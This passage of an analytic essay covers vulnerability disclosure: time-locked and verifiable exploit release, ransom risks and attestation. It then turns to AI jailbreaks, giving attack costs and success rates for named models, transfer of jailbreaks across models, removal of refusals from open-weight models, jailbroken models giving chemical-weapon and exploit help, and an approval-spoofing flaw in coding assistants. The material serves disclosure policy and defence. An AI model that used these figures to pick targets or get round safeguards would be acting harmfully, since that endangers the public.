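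*Threshold encryption* can time the release more accurately. Several organisations each hold a share of a signing key, and at fixed intervals enough of them cooperate to sign the number of the current round. That signature is the decryption key for everything people have encrypted to that round. The public service drand works this way. If too many organisations collude, they can open the exploit early, and if too many disappear, it stays locked. *Orchid Mantis*, by the developer unprovable (2026), combines drand's time locks with SP1 proofs and a public log.

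A time lock would help a lone researcher whose deadline a vendor might not take seriously. Once the ciphertext is public, neither a lawsuit nor a bribe can prevent its decryption. But the researcher can't delay it either, even for a good reason. Judging by Project Zero's record, a lock set for day 90 would have opened before the patch in about 15% of cases instead of 3%, because vendors could not have used the 14-day extension. Some of those vendors might have worked faster if they had faced a lock, but others would have released a patch on day 89, leaving users one day to install it.

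A lock set for day 120 avoids most of these cases. It also leaves more time for somebody else to find the flaw.

### One exchange from start to finish

Suppose the researcher wants a bounty for the overflow and the vendor is willing to deal. They could combine a designated-verifier proof with a contingent payment:

| Step | What the vendor knows afterwards | What the public knows afterwards |
|---|---|---|
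| The researcher sends the vendor a designated-verifier proof | The target, conditions and effect, and that an exploit exists | Nothing |
| The vendor offers $5,000, and the researcher privately sends c, y and the second proof | Also that k would unlock the exploit | Nothing |
| The vendor posts the payment | Nothing new | That somebody will pay for the number behind y |
| The researcher collects the payment | The 200-character name | The number k, which is useless without c |
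| The researcher explains the cause and tests the patch | The cause, and whether the patch works | Nothing new |
| The vendor releases the patch and an advisory | Nothing new | The flaw and how to fix it |

The researcher knows the exploit and could sell it to somebody else at any point. The fifth step also depends on the researcher's goodwill, because they already have the money.

Suppose the vendor never answers the first message. On day 30, the researcher publishes a proof of existence with two ciphertexts of the exploit, one encrypted under the vendor's key and one time-locked until day 120. The public learns the exploit's target, conditions and effect. It also learns that the vendor can already decrypt the exploit and that everyone else will be able to on day 120. The vendor gets the exploit as soon as an employee decrypts its copy. If nobody does, the vendor knows no more than the public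 until day 120.

Cryptography can't make the vendor open the file. A vendor who ignores reports may not even have published an encryption key, in which case the researcher would have to use a coordinator's. Users have 90 days to disconnect or replace the program, but attackers can spend that time searching for the flaw. At the combined rate of 0.2 per day used earlier for ten attackers, the flaw has about a one in 66 million chance of staying hidden for 90 days. If the notice attracts little interest and the rate is only 0.0025 per day, the chance is 80%.

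### When a payment becomes a ransom

In tripster-hackers' design, the researcher publishes a proof and a time-locked exploit, and the owner of the vulnerable program can pay to get the exploit early. The developers want to reward honest researchers, whom bounty programmes don't always pay as promised. But an owner who doesn't pay learns the details only when thieves do.

A contingent payment alone is an ordinary sale that leaves an owner who declines no worse off, and a time lock alone only sets a deadline. Combining them creates the threat, unless the owner gets the exploit whether or not it pays. The researcher in the example avoids the threat on day 30 by encrypting the exploit for the vendor free of charge, but gives up any protection against not being paid. No arrangement of ciphertexts can both guarantee the vendor the exploit and protect the researcher's payment, because the payment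 is enforceable only while the vendor lacks something it needs.

A vendor may find it cheaper to pay a researcher to keep quiet and then put off the patch, as tripster-hackers point out. A time lock prevents this bargain because the exploit will become public anyway.

Green and colleagues are too reassuring when they argue that proofs of exploits don't meaningfully increase anyone's power to blackmail, and only make exploit markets more trustworthy and easier to monitor. Without a proof, a blackmailer has to attack a live system, which risks detection, or hand over the exploit, which gives away what the victim would be paying for. A proof makes the threat credible without either drawback. A more trustworthy market would also benefit criminals who buy exploits, since a contingent payment works for any buyer. The licence for zkPoEX forbids extortion and ransomware, but it is unlikely to deter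 extortionists.

### A third party who inspects the exploit

Before this cryptography existed, a researcher could show the exploit to someone both sides trusted, who could vouch for it. Such an inspector can judge things that a guest program can't test, such as whether the explanation makes sense, how serious the flaw is, and whether the vendor deserves another two weeks. The inspector can also vouch for an exploit without naming its target, so attestation, unlike verifiable encryption and time locks, can reduce what the public learns.

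The warnings of December 2026 show how much then depends on who is vouching. ONCD, NSA, and CISA consulted the AI companies when judging how serious the discoveries were, and Anthropic and OpenAI consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. Outsiders therefore had two accounts of the discoveries that were not independent. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) quotes Edoardo Persichetti, who has done research in mathematical cryptography, as saying that such a warning from the NSA was "quite rare". Its rarity probably made people take it more seriously.

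Soghoian observes that many cryptographers regard the NSA as a malicious actor, even though it had provided the most useful technical information. He would rather have NIST speak for the government and have independent cryptographers briefed and free to talk. Information also seems to have leaked from the insiders. Within days, the security expert Bruce Schneier reported hearing from a reliable source which algorithm was affected.

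A machine can do part of the inspector's job. *Recurring Contingent Service Payment* (2022) lists a fair-exchange scheme by Tramèr and others that relies on trusted hardware, meaning a processor with a sealed area that its owner can't read or alter. Such a processor could run the exploit and sign the result. This would take less computation than a zero-knowledge proof, but everyone would have to trust the chip's manufacturer. Like a guest program, the processor also couldn't assess an explanation.

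### What people have used so far

Coordinators such as CERT/CC have long inspected real vulnerabilities as third parties, but the cryptographic combinations have no such record. Google's March 2026 announcement was the first use of zero-knowledge proofs to disclose a new vulnerability responsibly, according to Succinct's *Google Uses SP1 to Prove Quantum Security Threat*, though Succinct makes SP1 and has an interest in the claim. Google published the proofs without an encrypted copy of the details.

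There seems to be no public example of an exploit for an unpatched flaw being delivered through verifiable encryption, a designated-verifier proof, a contingent payment or a time lock. The contingent payment of 2016 was real, but it bought the solution to a puzzle. zkoranges calls zkPoEX a research prototype and supplies worked examples based on real exploits. zkPoEX can prove only attacks that fit in a single transaction. Orchid Mantis is experimental, at version 0.1, and its file format may still change.

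Even specialists in zero-knowledge proofs report bugs in the ordinary way. Wen and colleagues found 14 bugs in zkVMs, which protect billions of dollars on blockchains, and reported them privately to the maintainers through security email addresses and bug-bounty platforms. The maintainers confirmed and patched all 14 before Wen and colleagues submitted their paper.

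## Does the answer change when the flaw is in an AI model?

The exploits discussed so far work against ordinary software or a mathematical scheme, but large AI models can be exploited too. Developers train these models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with a chemical weapon, and many also run *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block dangerous questions or answers. A *jailbreak* is an input that gets past these safeguards. A *universal* jailbreak works for a wide range of forbidden requests, so an attacker can reuse it. For these exploits, the model is the target and its developer is the vendor.

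### How surprising is a jailbreak?

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests new models, had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested when it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025. The jailbroken models answered forbidden questions almost as accurately as similar models with no safeguards. The effort required has risen for the best-defended models, though not steadily:

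| Model | Forbidden subject | Time the institute's testers needed |
|---|---|---|
| A leading model of 2024–25 | Biological misuse | 10 minutes, with a publicly known technique |
| Another, released six months later | Biological misuse | Over 7 hours, with a new technique |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | Cyberattacks | 6 hours |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6, before release | Cyberattacks | Often "within hours" |

The GPT-5.5 figure comes from the news site The Decoder. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on security policy, quotes the GPT-5.6 result from OpenAI's safety report. The security company Penligent adds that the institute succeeded in every round of testing before launch.

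Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 may be an exception. Testers from several organisations, including the institute, had spent thousands of hours on it by June 2026 without finding a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. Anthropic still expects someone to find one eventually.

Suppose testers have found a universal jailbreak in all 20 models they tried. Laplace's rule, which estimates a probability from past successes and failures, gives a chance of (20 + 1)/(20 + 2), or about 95%, that the next model has one too. Proof that it does then gives a reader log₂(22/21), or about 0.07 bits of information.

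A more specific claim can be much more informative. Davies, who works at the institute, reports in *State of Jailbreaks* (2025) that testers needed 5 hours to get help with biological misuse but 10 minutes for other harmful content. A proof about the less protected subjects would surprise few people. But if specialists thought there was only a 5% chance that a single prompt could reliably defeat a model's biology safeguards, a proof that one could would provide log₂(1/0.05), or about 4.3 bits, of information. It would be informative because of which safeguard the prompt defeats, how often it works and how little effort it takes.

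### What a jailbreak is worth to an attacker

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the non-profit FAR.AI, estimates what that effort costs. The researchers built a toolkit that automatically combines known jailbreak techniques, and ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area, and estimated what an attacker using the toolkit would have to spend to find one. For Grok 4.5, the estimate was $58 for a jailbreak that worked in every area and $24 for one that covered just cyberattacks. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it was under $300. The researchers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

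The UK institute's experts had found some universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 Sol within hours, so the model's result doesn't mean that it has none. They had privileged access, and OpenAI had blocked the attacks they reported before launch. FAR.AI also cautions that its figures measure how hard it is to find an attack with its own toolkit, and that a skilled attacker could do better.

These prices fit the earlier search model. Suppose a universal jailbreak of a well-defended model is worth $20,000 to an attacker and costs $15,000 to find on average, if it exists. The attacker should search only if the chance that it exists exceeds 15,000/20,000, or 0.75. An attacker who puts the chance at 0.5 should search only after seeing a proof. If a jailbreak of another model is worth the same but costs $58 to find, the threshold is about 0.003, so anyone who wants it already has reason to look for it without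 a proof.

But an attacker may not need that model. Breaking into a hospital requires a flaw in the software the hospital runs, whereas an attacker who wants an AI model's help can use any model that is good enough. A jailbreak of the best-defended model is therefore valuable only for what that model can do beyond the models that can be jailbroken for less than $300. That may be a lot, particularly if the model is exceptionally good at hacking.

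This difference was central to the US government's dispute with Anthropic in June 2026. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the government barred foreign nationals from using it. Anthropic had no quick way to check nationality, so it cut off all users. It complained that the government's letter contained no details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. However, Anthropic had seen a report that it believed was the basis for the order. In that report, Amazon researchers described getting Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that demonstrated an exploit.

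Anthropic accepted that the technique worked but denied that it was dangerous. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model the company tried could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion. But Katie Moussouris, who read the report at Anthropic's request and said the company wasn't paying her, also thought Fable 5 had behaved as intended, according to an *Atlantic* article that Willison (2026) quotes. A zero-knowledge proof would have shown that the jailbreak existed, which wasn't in dispute, but not whether it was dangerous. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and users regained access the next day.

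Anthropic and several partners have drafted a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks. Anthropic scores a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily an attacker could obtain it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets the lowest rating whatever its other scores.

Anthropic illustrates the first criterion with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used software library. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw just before it became public in December 2021 would have been serious. Today the same jailbreak would rate zero, because every security scanner detects the flaw. A proof of existence could establish how many requests a jailbreak works on, but its readers would still have to compare the model's answers with what other tools can do, and that comparison goes out of date.

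A technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential scores zero on the scale for how easily an attacker could obtain it, even if the attacker has heard that it exists. This is reasonable for most models, because attackers already assume that some jailbreak exists.

### Why developers need examples

The vendor of the name-reading program can block every over-long name by adding one length check. A jailbreak has no single faulty line to fix, because a model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers set during training, and developers usually can't pick out a few of them to correct. Instead, they collect examples of the attack and use them to train the model to refuse or a classifier to recognise the attack. A public statement that a universal jailbreak exists contains no such examples.

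Anthropic used the details in Amazon's report to train a new classifier, and had it ready by the time the government lifted the controls, 18 days after the order. The company says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and the rest may yield information too vague to help an attacker. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. The 99% figure covers only the reported technique, so it doesn't measure how well the classifier would stop a different one.

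Developers also need the attack to test the repair. When people report jailbreaks, OpenAI reproduces them, changes its safeguards and retries the attacks. According to its safety overview, OpenAI also used jailbreaks from earlier testing to check its later model GPT-6 Astra. Even when developers have the attack, they can struggle to confirm that a repair works. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's safeguards several times after the UK institute broke them, but a configuration problem kept the institute from verifying the final version. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI blocked the attacks the institute had reported, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

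People disagree about how much a few examples help in fixing jailbreaks. Google has argued that reporting programmes are the wrong remedy because fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) reply in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after training on a few examples. Gleave runs FAR.AI, so their argument isn't independent of the leaderboard. Both claims may be true of different attacks. Anthropic's experience shows that developers can block a narrow technique quickly, but the GPT-5.6 tests suggest that a determined tester soon finds a variation.

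A developer who knows only that a jailbreak exists can search for examples. OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU hours, the equivalent of one GPU running for 80 years, to search for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. It then improved the model's safeguards based on what it found. A statement that names the subject area and the number of prompts would help a developer or an attacker direct a search like this.

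The developer may also have the jailbreak already. A researcher can crash the name-reading program at home without sending the vendor anything, but jailbreaking a model over the internet requires sending the attack to the developer's computers. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 conversations for 30 days, partly to study jailbreaks. If a proof gives the date and the subject, the developer can search its records for the conversation behind it, which is a narrower task than searching all possible prompts. This works only if the researcher publishes the proof before the developer deletes the records.

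### Which copies a fix can reach

Most leading models run only on computers that the developer or its partners control. When Anthropic adds a classifier to such a model, the classifier protects every user without anyone having to install a patch. In the earlier race between a vendor and ten attackers, the wait for users to update reduced the vendor's chance of success to almost zero. The developer of a hosted model avoids most of that wait, although it still needs time to train and test the fix.

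Developers of *open-weight* models publish the numbers that make up the model, so anyone can run a copy. The UK institute notes that a developer can't patch a jailbreak in copies that other people run. Those people can also switch off classifiers and cheaply remove the model's trained refusals. Davies reports that open-weight models were about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. Attackers learn almost nothing from a proof that an open-weight model has a jailbreak, and a private report helps the developer only with its next release.

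Open-weight models also limit how long a jailbreak of a closed model is worth keeping secret. The institute cited outside estimates that open-weight models trailed the best closed models by four to eight months. Once an open-weight model has the same dangerous ability, an attacker can use that model without any jailbreak. Keeping the jailbreak secret until then still gives people time to prepare.

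### When one jailbreak works on several models

Developers train their models in similar ways, so a jailbreak for one often works on others. In September 2025 Barton-Cooper, who manages research at the AI safety programme MATS, found that the same prompt worked on three of four leading models. Later tests used the prompt with 179 harmful requests on each of 23 models from seven developers. It still succeeded almost every time against DeepSeek's open-weight models but never against Claude Opus 4.6, although it had always worked on the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

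Old jailbreaks can also carry over to new models from the same developer. In *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, Hall (2026) reports that the security company 0DIN tested jailbreaks it already knew about and found 130 that worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. Anthropic's safeguards had evidently improved, but the suspension cut short the Fable 5 tests, so 11 is a minimum. 0DIN also has a commercial interest in showing that jailbreaks remain common.

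Someone who finds a jailbreak that works on several models has to tell several developers. A public proof that names one model puts the others at risk, because attackers will try whatever they find on every model they can reach. If the finder waits to publish the prompt until every developer has a fix, the publication date depends on the slowest one.

If the affected models include open-weight ones, waiting until all of them are fixed means never publishing, because nobody can fix the existing copies. But users of open-weight models can already remove the safeguards, so a published jailbreak gives them little new ability. It makes more sense to wait until the developers of hosted models have fixed theirs, and to help open-weight developers with future releases.

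### Where a researcher can report a jailbreak

Barton-Cooper and Gleave reviewed the options in August 2026. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had a definite route for reporting jailbreaks, and most of it was subject to a non-disclosure agreement (NDA):

| Developer and subject | How to report | What the researcher can expect |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Bounty programme, for accepted applicants | An NDA that forbids disclosure without consent, even after a fix |
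| OpenAI: the same weapons | Bounty programme, for accepted applicants | An NDA that covers prompts, answers, findings and messages |
| Anthropic: cyberattacks using Fable 5 | Programme open to anyone | No payment and no NDA; may publish at a coordinated time and tell other affected developers |
| Google | A "thumbs-down" button or a legal complaint form | No guarantee that anyone will act |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | An email address | No set process |
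| Meta | Excludes jailbreaks from its vulnerability programme | No reporting route |

An ordinary embargo ends when the patch comes out or the deadline passes, but the NDAs in these bounty programmes can last indefinitely. A participant in OpenAI's programme presumably couldn't publish even a proof that a jailbreak exists, because its existence is itself a finding. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also point out that neither bounty programme clearly allows a participant to warn a second developer whose model has the same flaw.

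Secrecy protects people while a jailbreak still works, and a published prompt for chemical weapons would be dangerous in a way that most software exploits are not. These risks justify keeping the prompt and the model's answers secret, perhaps permanently, but not hiding how many reports of serious jailbreaks a company received or how long it took to fix them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that NDAs let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable delay, and report it to governments and other affected developers.

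Researchers who refuse an NDA have few good choices. Testing for harmful answers can break a developer's terms of use, and the legal protection companies offer security researchers may not apply. Developers also grade most reports themselves by criteria they don't publish, and they have an interest in calling a jailbreak minor. Some may prefer not to acknowledge a report at all. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who worry that a written record of a risk could later help someone sue the company for negligence.

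The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, has arranged an agreement for developers to share information about jailbreaks and defences. Outsiders don't know how much developers use it, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the forum to publish that. In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford, Princeton and other universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws to the coordinator CERT/CC. It could spare researchers from contacting each developer separately, but its success depends on developers choosing to respond.

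### Two jailbreaks reported in private

The UK institute's work on GPT-5.6 followed the usual order of coordinated disclosure. The institute tested the model before release and gave OpenAI the jailbreaks it found, which OpenAI blocked before launch. On 9 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that the institute had found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks, but it withheld the prompts. It also disclosed that the jailbreaks worked on long tasks such as developing exploits and that many had taken only hours to find.

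The announcement disclosed about as much as a proof of existence would. The public learned the target, the type of harm and the effort required, but had to rely on the word of two organisations instead of a proof. OpenAI had little reason to invent a flaw in its own product. The announcement could encourage attackers by showing that experts had needed only a few hours, but OpenAI had already received the attacks and blocked them.

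Barton-Cooper had a harder time without that kind of access. After finding the prompt that worked on three of four models, Barton-Cooper began reporting it wherever there was a channel. One report, an October 2025 email to SpaceXAI, included redacted evidence that the company's model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. It received only an automated reply. Grok models resisted the prompt much better in later tests, but SpaceXAI hasn't confirmed whether it acted on the report.

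Barton-Cooper later published the results for all 23 models and a very general account of the techniques, each of which other researchers had already described. The prompt and how its parts fitted together remained private, though developers and government institutes could request a fuller report. Barton-Cooper recognised that a public list of weak models could show attackers which ones to target, but published it partly to raise awareness and encourage developers to improve. Someone who hadn't seen this jailbreak had meanwhile published one built on similar ideas, so the details may not have been very hard to rediscover.

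### Flaws in the software around a model

Many products that use AI also contain ordinary vulnerabilities. In July 2026 the security company Wiz disclosed a flaw it called GhostApproval in six AI programming assistants. These assistants ask the user for permission before changing files, but a malicious project could make the request misleading. The user might then approve a change outside the project's folder, which in the worst case let an attacker run code on the computer.

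The fault was in how the software handled files and displayed the request, so the companies could fix it without retraining a model. Amazon and Cursor released patched versions with entries in the public vulnerability catalogue, and Google fixed its product. Two smaller companies were still working on fixes. Anthropic disputed that the behaviour was a vulnerability, but it had added a warning to its assistant nine days before it received Wiz's report.

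The earlier conclusions about ordinary software apply unchanged to a flaw like this. How to handle a reported AI vulnerability therefore depends on whether the repair changes the program or the model's learned behaviour.

### Could anyone prove a jailbreak in zero knowledge?

There seems to be no published zero-knowledge proof of a jailbreak, though some of the necessary tools exist. zkLLM and zkGPT can prove that a particular language model produced a particular output, and *zkLLMPoT* (2026) extends this kind of proof to how a model was trained. For a jailbreak, the secret witness would be the prompt. The proof would have to show that the model's answers to a public set of forbidden requests satisfied a checking program, and a program that reliably recognises harmful answers is hard to write.

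The prover would also have to show that the jailbreak didn't succeed by luck. A language model's output is partly random, so a researcher could run a poor jailbreak many times and prove only the best run. Requiring success on many requests solves this. If a prompt works 10% of the time and each attempt is independent, its chance of succeeding on at least 75 of 100 requests is less than one in 10⁵⁰, so repeating the test until it passed would be impractical.

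A more basic obstacle is that outside researchers don't have the numbers that make up a closed model. Anyone can run the name-reading program and prove what happened, but only the developer can run Claude or ChatGPT inside a proof system. The proof would also have to cover the classifiers around the model. SecurityWeek reports that when a researcher posted supposed jailbreaks of Fable 5, Anthropic replied that overcoming the model's refusals doesn't disable its separate classifiers.

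Anthropic also said that Fable 5 hadn't produced some of the posted answers. Outsiders couldn't check this, and a proof could have settled it. Developers could make such proofs practical by attaching a digital signature to every answer. A researcher could then prove possession of a signed conversation that meets the stated conditions, without revealing the prompt or running the model. But the developer would have to sign evidence against its own product, and developers who don't answer reports seem unlikely to volunteer.
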